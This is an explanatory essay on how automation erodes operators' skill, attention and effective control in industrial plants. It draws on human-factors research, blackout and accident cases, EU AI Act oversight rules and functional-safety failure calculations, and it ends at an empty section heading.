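"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator then has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

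Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of only watching, an operator who was once experienced may control the process like a beginner. If the process then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last action was a mistake. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

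Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people remember best what they use often. If a controller failed once every three years and five crews shared the shifts, each crew would deal with a failure about once in 15 years. Bainbridge considers classroom teaching a poor substitute for experience, because people don't understand or remember much of what they never practise.

Operators need up-to-date information about the process as well as skill. Bainbridge writes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

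A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. Operators at the Yokkaichi plant had a similar problem when the learned controller moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

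Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most investment in operator training, because people rarely have to step in. Many operators in 1983 had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and she doubted that later generations would have them. Even an operator who was 25 then is now 68 and has probably retired.

### Watching a screen where little happens

Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance (watching for rare events) as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. People who control a process by hand will notice odd behaviour in the readings they use, but they may be just as poor at noticing changes in readings they don't use.

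Researchers disagree about why attention declines. One theory is that people stop putting effort into a dull task and carry on mindlessly. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this theory in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* by measuring the mental work and stress people reported during two types of vigilance task. They concluded that attention declines because watching takes effort that people can't keep up. If they are right, telling operators to concentrate harder will help little, and a break or a different task would probably help more.

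A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write readings in a log. Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She therefore thinks an audible automatic alarm has to monitor the readings, but she asks who will notice when the alarm system itself fails. Twenty years later, operators in Ohio took almost an hour and a half to report that their screens had stopped updating.

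### Complacency and the cost of checking

People also pay less attention to equipment that has been working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using 40 participants and a flight simulation on a personal computer. During four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

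The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

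This difference disappeared when the participants had nothing to do except monitor, and they detected the failures very efficiently. So the complacency in this experiment came from how people divided their attention among several tasks. Control room operators usually have to divide their attention too. The board operator at Texas City was running two other process units while the tower filled. The result doesn't contradict the half-hour limit on vigilance, because each session lasted only half an hour and presumably included many more malfunctions than a real shift would.

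Checking less often can be a reasonable use of time, even though the word "complacency" makes it sound like a character flaw. Suppose a manual check takes two minutes. If one check in 50 finds a fault, the operator spends 100 minutes for each fault found. If one check in 5,000 finds a fault, the operator spends about 167 hours, or four working weeks, for each one. An operator with other urgent work will check less. Whether this is also sensible for the company depends on how much damage an undetected fault could do, which the operator may not know.

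A related problem is automation bias, in which people rely on an automatic aid instead of looking for information themselves. It produces errors of omission, when people don't act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. The Ohio operators made an error of omission when they relied on their silent alarms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, reports that automation bias affects beginners and experts, whether they work alone or in teams.

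### When better equipment leads to more missed failures

When a controller becomes more reliable, operators get less practice and have less reason to check it, so they may catch a smaller share of its failures. Whether they miss more failures in total depends on how much the controller has improved.

| Controller | Failures a year | Share that operators catch | Failures missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
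| Old | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Slightly better | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| Much better | 1 | 0% | 1 |

In this invented example, the slightly better controller fails half as often, but the operators miss more failures because they catch only 40% of them. With the much better controller, they miss fewer failures even if they catch none. This effect is therefore no reason to prefer unreliable equipment, but a company can't halve its estimate of undetected failures just because the new controller fails half as often. It should also expect the remaining failures to last longer and do more damage, since nobody is likely to interrupt them.

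The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues supports only part of this explanation. Participants whose automated routine had constant reliability did worse as a group, but that group included people whose routine was consistently unreliable. The experiment shows the effect of steady behaviour more clearly than the effect of high reliability. Equipment can be steady without being very reliable, although a very reliable controller is also steady because operators see the same good result every day.

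### Losing track of the process

Operators who notice a failure may still respond slowly if they have not been controlling the process themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It involves losing situation awareness, the knowledge of what state the system is in and what it will probably do next.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to give advice. When the system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from actively making decisions to passively receiving them.

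Supervisors can miss a failure without being complacent, because a person can watch a display carefully and still not follow what is happening. An operator who opens a valve expects the level to fall and checks whether it does. If a computer opens the valve instead, the operator may see the same numbers without expecting anything, and so be less surprised by a wrong result.

Feedback control makes the problem worse because it can "camouflage" a failure, as Bainbridge puts it. With the weakening chlorine pump described earlier, an operator might not have to take over until the pump had no capacity left.

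### Does more automation make failures worse?

A higher degree of automation (DOA) should help people more on ordinary days but leave them less able to cope when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The idea rests on a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, which covered 18 experiments.

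Each of those experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the same job or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 (the measure always fell with more automation) to +1 (it always rose), with 0 meaning no consistent relation.

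| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages support the lumberjack effect, but results varied a lot between experiments. Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. The correlations also don't show how large the effects were, because the researchers ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant. A small but reliable difference counted as much as a large one.

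Among the experiments in the set, the trade-off was strongest in one by Li, Wickens and colleagues, where participants controlled a simulated robotic arm. More automation consistently improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also consistently reduced situation awareness.

The researchers suggest that the greatest risk comes when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, more automation was associated with better routine performance (average correlation +0.68) but worse performance after a failure (−0.90). The second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments.

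If the boundary is real, it could matter for AI assistants in control rooms. A tool that summarises alarms leaves the operator to choose what to do, while one that recommends opening a particular breaker makes much of that choice for them. This is an inference, because all 18 experiments predate today's language models. A chatbot that explains its recommendation might keep operators more involved than the aids in those experiments did, or it might persuade them to stop thinking about the problem.

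### Do students behave like plant operators?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such results may hold for tasks students can learn in a few hours but don't justify predictions about complex workplaces. They separated out the four experiments with other participants and added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators. The figures are again correlations with more automation.

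| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel without expertise in the task | −0.82 | No figure | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 | No figure | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | No figure | No figure |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | No figure | +1 |

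The result for the nuclear operators looks very different from the averages for all 18 experiments. These operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, and used four levels of automation for their procedures. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, and the effect was large. This may be because automating routine steps gave trained operators more time to think about the plant.

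But only the results for air traffic controllers include performance after a failure. The five experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether professionals cope worse when highly automated equipment fails, which is the most important question for silent failures. They give good reason to doubt the general rule, but they don't show that professionals are safe from the problem.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect directly with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and did not find the predicted trade-off. In their reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the degree of automation had no effect but deny that the study was a proper test. The result calls for caution because operators who gain nothing from automation in routine work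 may never come to depend on it, so they have little to lose when it fails.

Experts also seem to become complacent about automation, and simple practice doesn't overcome this, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The results for nuclear operators may also depend on their training and on working in crews. An operator alone on a night shift at a small water plant has neither the same training nor colleagues to ask.

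Jamieson and Skraaning also object that real plants don't have a single degree of automation. A process plant combines protective devices, controllers, scripts and programs, and they consider any attempt to put the whole combination on one scale speculative. Jamieson attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anybody found such scales useful, and nobody said yes. The scales are still popular with researchers. Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industrial systems, describes the trade-offs as "clear" and cites the 2014 meta-analysis.

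More data from professionals would help to settle the dispute, but they are hard to get because there are few licensed operators and full-scope simulators are expensive. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses controlled experiments with licensed operators, records from their training sessions, and laboratory studies of novices. One of its programmes also includes formerly licensed operators.

### Too many alarms

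Operators can also miss a failure after an alarm has correctly reported it. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them. About 100 went off within minutes at Three Mile Island. If an operator needs ten seconds to read and judge each one, 100 alarms take nearly 17 minutes, and more will arrive in the meantime.

Control rooms gained more alarms when computers made them easier to add. In older control rooms, each alarm needed its own wiring and a place on a crowded panel, so engineers sometimes had to remove one to add another. In a computerised control room, they only have to type in a limit. Some installers set alarms at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range out of habit, and companies often added another alarm after each mistake. Bainbridge had already warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators more than help them.

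Frequent false alarms do a slower kind of damage, because they teach operators that an alarm usually means nothing. This can happen even with a good detector if the fault is rare. Suppose a dangerous leak occurs in one shift out of 1,000. The detector catches 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm in only 2% of the shifts without one. In 1,000 shifts, operators can expect about one real alarm and 20 false ones, so the probability that any particular alarm is real is

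$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 4.7\%$$

After a few years, most operators will assume that a leak alarm is false, and they will be right about 95% of the time. Some will silence it before they investigate. If there is a real leak, it then goes unnoticed just as it would if the detector had failed, although the control system will have recorded that the alarm worked.

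Distrust and complacency can exist in the same control room. An operator may ignore a leak detector that has often been wrong and never check a level gauge that has always been right. General advice to trust automation less would make the operator more likely to ignore the detector, while the opposite advice would further discourage checking the gauge. Operators need to know how reliable each instrument is, which is hard to learn from experience when real faults are rare.

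Distrust can also lead operators to switch off automation that works. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She connects this with skill and status, since a job reduced to monitoring is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. Switching to manual may have kept those operators in practice, though the product presumably suffered.

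### What helps people notice

Varying the reliability of the automatic routine improved detection in the 1993 experiment, but no plant would deliberately make its real controller less reliable. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. A simulator avoids much of this problem, because operators can practise with a faulty controller while knowing that the real one rarely fails.

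It's less clear how much such training helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Practice with deliberate failures is more specific than ordinary instruction and might work better, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used it. Trainers also can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

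Another approach is to give part of the work back to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two ways of deciding when to do this, one based on a model and the other on the person's measured performance, and found that both improved monitoring. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Hand control would also expose some hidden faults, because an operator who has to run a pump at 90% to get the usual concentration will probably ask why.

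Other researchers have proposed a permanent division of work between person and computer. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compares various such divisions in a simulated control task and describes intermediate ones as a way to keep operators involved. The 2014 meta-analysis casts doubt on the simple rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to bring some extra risk. It recommends that people keep at least part of the job of choosing and carrying out actions if recovering from failures is a serious concern.

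Better displays, such as ones that show the target next to the measured value, should also help. The meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display changed the trade-off, but it included too few experiments to rule out an effect. Operators can also neglect a display for the same reason they neglect the process it shows. Bainbridge writes that they won't watch a screen if the computer behind it is very unlikely to fail.

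Adding computer advice can make operators perform worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which this happened because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer's. She argues that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use a method and speed they can follow, even when another method would be more efficient. A learned controller made up of thousands of fitted numbers doesn't meet that condition.

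## When is human control only nominal, and what harm does that do?

Human control is nominal when it exists on paper but can't change the outcome. This happens when a supervisor doesn't notice a fault, doesn't have enough time to respond, or lacks either equipment that carries out the response or permission to use it.

Nominal control does harm because other people rely on it. A company may leave out protection that would have worked, the public may blame an operator who could not have prevented the accident, and a regulator may approve a system because somebody is watching it.

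### Four conditions for effective control

A person has effective control over an automatic system only if they can learn of the fault, have time to act, have a working way to intervene, and have the authority to use it.

At Texas City, the operator had hours to act and a valve that worked, but the display misled him about the level. At Buncefield, the emergency stop button on the screen did not work because nobody had connected it. It is harder to tell from accident reports whether operators had the authority to intervene. During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the learned controller. They may only have wanted advice, but an operator who feels obliged to ask loses time, and might not ask at all in the middle of the night.

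The time condition involves more than a quick reaction:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

The last term on the left is the time the process needs to respond. At Texas City, the hot liquid kept rising after the crew opened the outlet valve, so an operator who found the fault then would have been too late.

An intervention succeeds only if all four conditions hold, so its chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each one assuming that the conditions before it hold. For an operator to fail only one time in 10, each condition has to hold about 97.4% of the time. One weak condition also limits the benefit of improving the rest. If operators learn of only 10% of a certain kind of fault, and each of the other conditions holds 95% of the time, they succeed in 8.6% of cases. Perfect training, valves and authority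 would raise that to only 10%.

### An hour in Ohio and 90 seconds in Spain

The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 failed different conditions.

| Condition | Ohio, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can learn of the fault | No, until about 20 minutes before the wider cascade | Partly, since screens showed the voltage but not some of the causes |
| Has time to act | About 61 minutes from the first of the main line failures to the wider cascade | About 90 seconds |
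| Has a working means | Weak, with few breakers that could disconnect customers remotely | Too slow, because staff switched the reactors by hand |
| Has the authority | Apparently yes, since written procedures included disconnecting customers | Yes for switching reactors, but not for changing the rules for wind and solar plants |

FirstEnergy's operators had an hour, which was enough time to discuss the problem, call their neighbours and disconnect customers, but they spent most of it believing that nothing was wrong. In Spain, operators would have had very little time even with a perfect display. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, so an operator who spent ten seconds on each alarm could have dealt with nine and would have had no time left to act. The peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe only 22 seconds after the Granada site was lost.

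The two cases therefore call for different remedies. In Ohio, a warning that the alarm program had stopped would have helped. In Spain, a minute and a half was too short for anyone to deliberate, so it would have been more useful to automate the switching of reactors or have more plants adjust the voltage automatically.

On a longer timescale, Red Eléctrica in Spain had the knowledge and time to act, but it lacked the authority while it waited for the regulator to approve new rules for wind and solar plants.

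### Why nominal control can be worse than none

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to check whether a plant has enough safeguards. They estimate how often a fault starts a dangerous sequence of events, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 years, the operator fails to respond one time in 10, and a safety system fails one time in 100:

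$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \text{ accidents per year}$$

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A silent fault can break that assumption.

| Situation | Operator fails | Safety system fails | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated on paper | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 | One in 10,000 years |
| Operator can't know of the fault | Every time | 1 time in 100 | One in 1,000 years |
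| Safety system also uses the failed sensor | Every time | Every time | One in 10 years |

In the last row, a single broken sensor causes the fault, misleads the operator and disables the safety system, so every fault becomes an accident. The plant is a thousand times more dangerous than its paperwork shows, even though the arithmetic is correct.

When a safety calculation gives credit to an operator who can't learn of the fault, the company may leave out protection that would work. Suppose the company accepts at most one accident in 10,000 years. With the operator's credit, the plant meets this target on paper, so the company adds nothing, and the plant actually has one accident in 1,000 years. Without the credit, the calculation shows that actual rate, so the company has to add something, such as an independent level switch that fails one time in 10. The switch reduces accidents to one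 in 10,000 years. If the original safety system shares the failed sensor, the switch still reduces accidents from one in 10 years to one in 100.

Misinformed operators can also do damage directly. At Three Mile Island, operators had the time, means and authority to intervene, and they cut back emergency pumps that were working correctly. If misinformed operators switched off a working safety system in one fault out of 50, the system in this example would fail to act in about 3% of faults instead of 1%. Accidents would then happen about once in 336 years, roughly three times as often as with no operator.

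The same problem can arise with AI that only gives advice. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, says a control function should not be its own final protection layer. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes the person who receives an AI system's advice as the final barrier between the recommendation and its consequences. The person can be that barrier only if they have some other way to learn that the advice is wrong. If the same AI also interprets the alarms, the operator, like the safety system in the last row of the table, depends on the source that has failed.

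Koelemij acknowledges that an AI's advice can shape how operators read alarms and set priorities. He proposes denying the AI access to protective equipment, so that the AI can't change shutdown logic or trip settings (the limits at which equipment shuts down) or bypass a safeguard. His article is a practitioner's opinion and reports no data, but the principle doesn't depend on how good the AI is, since it rests on the assumption that every controller and every person will eventually be wrong.

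### Blame for the person at the controls

After an accident, people tend to look first at whoever was in charge at the time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the technology is protected at the person's expense.

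Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main cases. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A news agency's story about a later report by the nuclear regulator also began with the operators, and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it especially hard to control. Elish points to people who were not in the control room that night. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had also been told to save time and money by cutting corners on valve tests.

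She accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to an explanation that stops there. As at Texas City, replacing the operators would have left the misleading instruments in place.

This kind of blame also gives companies a poor incentive, because a supervisor who can't really intervene may still be useful as someone to blame, and costs less than a second sensor and a redesigned display. Elish writes that people can end up in this role accidentally or intentionally. Her opening example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

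Investigators can avoid this pattern. ENTSO-E assigned the investigation of the Iberian blackout to a panel of 49 members, chaired by experts from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel blamed a combination of many interacting factors, which gives engineers more to fix than a single cause would.

### Rules that ask for what people can't do

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of automation by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green examined 40 such policies for government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, while the evidence suggests that people can't perform the functions the policies give them. As a result, he argues, a rule that requires oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, since the agency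 can point to the person in charge without showing that this person catches the algorithm's mistakes.

Green's evidence comes from government decision-making, and oversight in a control room could be easier or harder. Plant operators can train on simulators, and physical measurements sometimes contradict the computer within minutes. But operators may have far less time than an official reviewing a file. Green's argument applies most clearly to silent failures, where the operator has no sign that anything needs review.

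### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes its strictest general requirements on systems it classifies as "high-risk". Under one of these requirements, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that supply such systems) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

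Under the article, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They should remain aware of automation bias.

These provisions correspond fairly well to three of the four conditions. Monitoring and interpretation concern knowledge, the stop button is a means, and the power to override is part of authority. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't mention the time a person needs, although it requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A stop button suits many robot arms, which can simply halt, but a grid needs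 voltage control every second, so stopping a controller there is safe only if another one takes over.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The Act asks providers to enable awareness of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. For example, a supplier that puts a warning in the manual still can't decide how many process units one operator has to run at night.

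How regulators test for compliance will largely determine whether nominal control satisfies Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a plant has a stop button and a trained operator. An experiment could measure how many hidden faults operators catch in time in a simulator. Operators would have to catch 29 out of 29 faults to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 10. Even that result might overstate their performance, since people in a test expect something to go wrong.

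### Which control systems the Act covers, and when

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and many controllers may not qualify. One way to qualify is as a "safety component" in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, because it has a direct safety function, and contrasts it with AI that optimises a network or manages repair requests. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this route a "narrow gateway".

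According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines classify a system only by its intended purpose, so a grid company could not avoid the rules by having an operator approve each action. This removes one reason to employ a purely nominal supervisor.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience. But it also states that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier of a learned controller that doses chlorine into drinking water could describe its purpose as automation, yet an overdose could injure people, so the second provision seems to make the controller a safety component. It is not yet clear how regulators will reconcile this provision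 with a test based on intended purpose.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements, which had been due on 2 August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI system | Position under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply | Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system under one of the product laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I | Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028 |
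| Safety component in machinery, which includes industrial robots | Article 14 doesn't apply directly, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 |

Chemical plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure, so Article 14 would apply to a learned controller on a distillation column in Europe only through a product law, if at all.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union extends the exemption to further units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. If retraining a learned controller on new data doesn't count as a significant design change, a plant could run one for decades, with regular new versions, without ever having to show that anyone can oversee it.

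### The case for keeping people in control

None of this shows that plants would be safer without operators, because people do rescue abnormal situations. When the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, someone closed the backup valve. Low reactor power made that rescue easier, but a person still had to work out what was wrong.

People can also recognise that a rule no longer fits the situation. The relay on the Sammis–Star line and the data centres' counters in Virginia followed their settings in circumstances nobody had planned for. Given time, a person might have judged differently, but a relay has to act far faster than anyone can think.

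Mark Bailey, of the US National Intelligence University, argues for keeping manual overrides in his HSToday column *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. He worries about learned models operating in conditions absent from their training data, such as an unprecedented heat wave. He says keeping overrides takes "more than putting a person 'in the loop'", because engineers have to design the system so that human judgement can prevail when it matters. He gives no figures on how often overrides succeed.

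Operators can be valuable overall and still fail in most of the accidents that happen, as a variation on the earlier calculation shows. Suppose 80% of faults are visible and operators miss 10% of those, while the other 20% are silent and operators miss all of them. With the same safety system as before, the plant has one accident in about 3,600 years, compared with one in 1,000 years without operators. The operators therefore prevent 72% of accidents. But silent faults cause 71% of the accidents that remain, so anyone who reads only accident reports will conclude that operators nearly always fail.

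The critics' evidence is strongest for particular events in which investigators documented the missing condition, such as the stalled alarms in Ohio and the 90 seconds in Spain. It is much weaker on how often human control fails overall. The defenders rely mostly on individual cases, partly because a successful rescue rarely leads to a public inquiry, and their evidence is strongest for faults that people can see and have minutes or hours to correct. Restoring the Iberian grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, which gave operators far more time to use their judgement than the collapse did.

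Layer-of-protection analysis can allow for both findings because it treats each initiating fault separately. An engineer can assume the operator will stop nine out of ten overflows when a working alarm leaves half an hour to close a valve, and will stop none when the fault is in the gauge the operator would have to read.

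## How are hidden faults in safety equipment counted and found?

The layer-of-protection calculation above assumed a safety system that fails one time in 100. Engineers calculate this figure from how often safety devices break and how long a broken one stays unnoticed. They can't measure it by waiting for emergencies, because a high-level switch may go years without being needed to stop a tank from overfilling.

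This work is part of functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment for keeping a process safe. The field's general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The calculation works well for switches and valves, which wear out, but poorly for software and even worse for learned models.

### Safe, detected and undetected failures

Some tanks have a switch that should close the inlet valve when the liquid gets too high. If the switch signals a high level when the tank is half empty, the valve closes unnecessarily. Engineers count this as a safe failure. It costs money, but staff find out at once.

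A dangerous failure leaves the switch unable to close the valve. If a wire breaks and the electronics detect the loss of signal, they send a fault message and a technician repairs the switch. This is a dangerous detected failure. If the float sticks in its low position, the signal stays normal, and the result is a dangerous undetected failure that lasts until somebody tests the switch or the tank overfills.

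Failures accumulate only if they go undetected. If technicians take 24 hours to repair a detected failure, a tank is unprotected for a day. With yearly tests, an undetected failure lasts six months on average, about 180 times as long.

Whether a failure is classified as safe or dangerous depends on what the device is for. A valve jamming shut is a safe failure on a tank inlet but a dangerous one on a cooling line.

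### How likely is one device to fail when needed?

Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and $\tau$ the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the device works. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that the device has failed by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that product is small. The average over the whole interval is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD):

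$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

Two failures per million hours means one failure in 57 years on average. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours,

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{2 \times 10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0088$$

so the device would fail to respond to about one emergency in 114. A plant with 300 such devices would have two or three broken ones at any moment, and nobody would know which.

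IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that rarely has to act, SIL 1 covers 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 covers 0.01 down to 0.001, and each further level is ten times stricter. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. The device here falls within SIL 2. If the company tested the same device every two years instead, the probability would double to 0.0175 and the device would drop to SIL 1.

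### Why a second device helps less than it seems

A second, identical device can be added so that either one can stop the flow alone. If the two failed independently, the probability that both had failed by time $t$ would be $(\lambda t)^2$. Its average over the year would be $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, or about 0.0001, which is 1/86 of the average for one device.

But some causes disable both devices at once, such as corrosion, a wrong setting or a batch of bad parts. Engineers describe these common-cause failures by a fraction $\beta$ of each device's failures:

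$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

With $\beta = 10\%$, the first term is about 0.00008 and the second about 0.00088. The total is 0.00096, so common causes account for more than 90% of it.

| Arrangement | Share of failures from a common cause | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One device | – | 0.0088 |
| Two devices | 20% | 0.0018 |
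| Two devices | 10% | 0.00096 |
| Three devices | 10% | 0.00088 |
| Two devices | 2% | 0.00027 |

In this simple model, where a common cause disables every device, a third device improves the result by only 9%, and a tenth would add almost nothing. Cutting the common causes from 10% to 2% makes the pair more than three times as reliable without extra equipment.

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish root causes from coupling factors to find ways to reduce these failures. Corrosion could be the root cause of a failed switch. The coupling factor explains why the neighbouring switch failed too, such as being the same model in the same damp corner. A second device that measures in a different way, sits elsewhere and has a different maintenance crew removes several coupling factors.

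Staggering the tests also reduces the risk from common-cause failures. If technicians test one device in January and the other in July, and check both whenever they find a fault, such a failure stays hidden for three months on average instead of six. The pair's probability of failure falls to about 0.0005 with the same number of routine tests.

### What diagnostics and proof tests miss

Many devices test themselves continuously. If a device has five dangerous failures per million hours and its diagnostics detect 60% of them, two per million hours remain undetected, as in the example above. Diagnostics that detected 90% would lower the probability of failure to 0.0022. But electronic self-checks mostly cover the electronics, and can't easily show whether a valve that has stood open for a year will still close.

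Staff look for the remaining faults with proof tests, which exercise the safety function itself. The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and leaves the device working, but real tests may miss faults or leave the device faulty.

A technician who presses a test button may confirm that the alarm sounds without ever checking that the float moves. Suppose the yearly test can reveal 80% of hidden faults, and the other 20% stay until the company replaces the device after ten years:

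$$0.8 \times 0.0088 + 0.2 \times \frac{2 \times 10^{-6} \times 87{,}600}{2} \approx 0.025$$

The device is nearly three times worse than its records suggest. Most of the risk now comes from faults the test can't find, so testing more often would help little.

A test can also create the fault it is meant to find, as could happen with the test lever at Buncefield. If technicians leave the device disabled after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, this mistake adds 0.01 to the probability of failure. Monthly tests would reduce the contribution of worn hardware from 0.0088 to 0.0007 but would not change the 0.01, because every test is another chance to make the mistake. Having a second person check the device after each test would help more.

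### What plants learn from their tests

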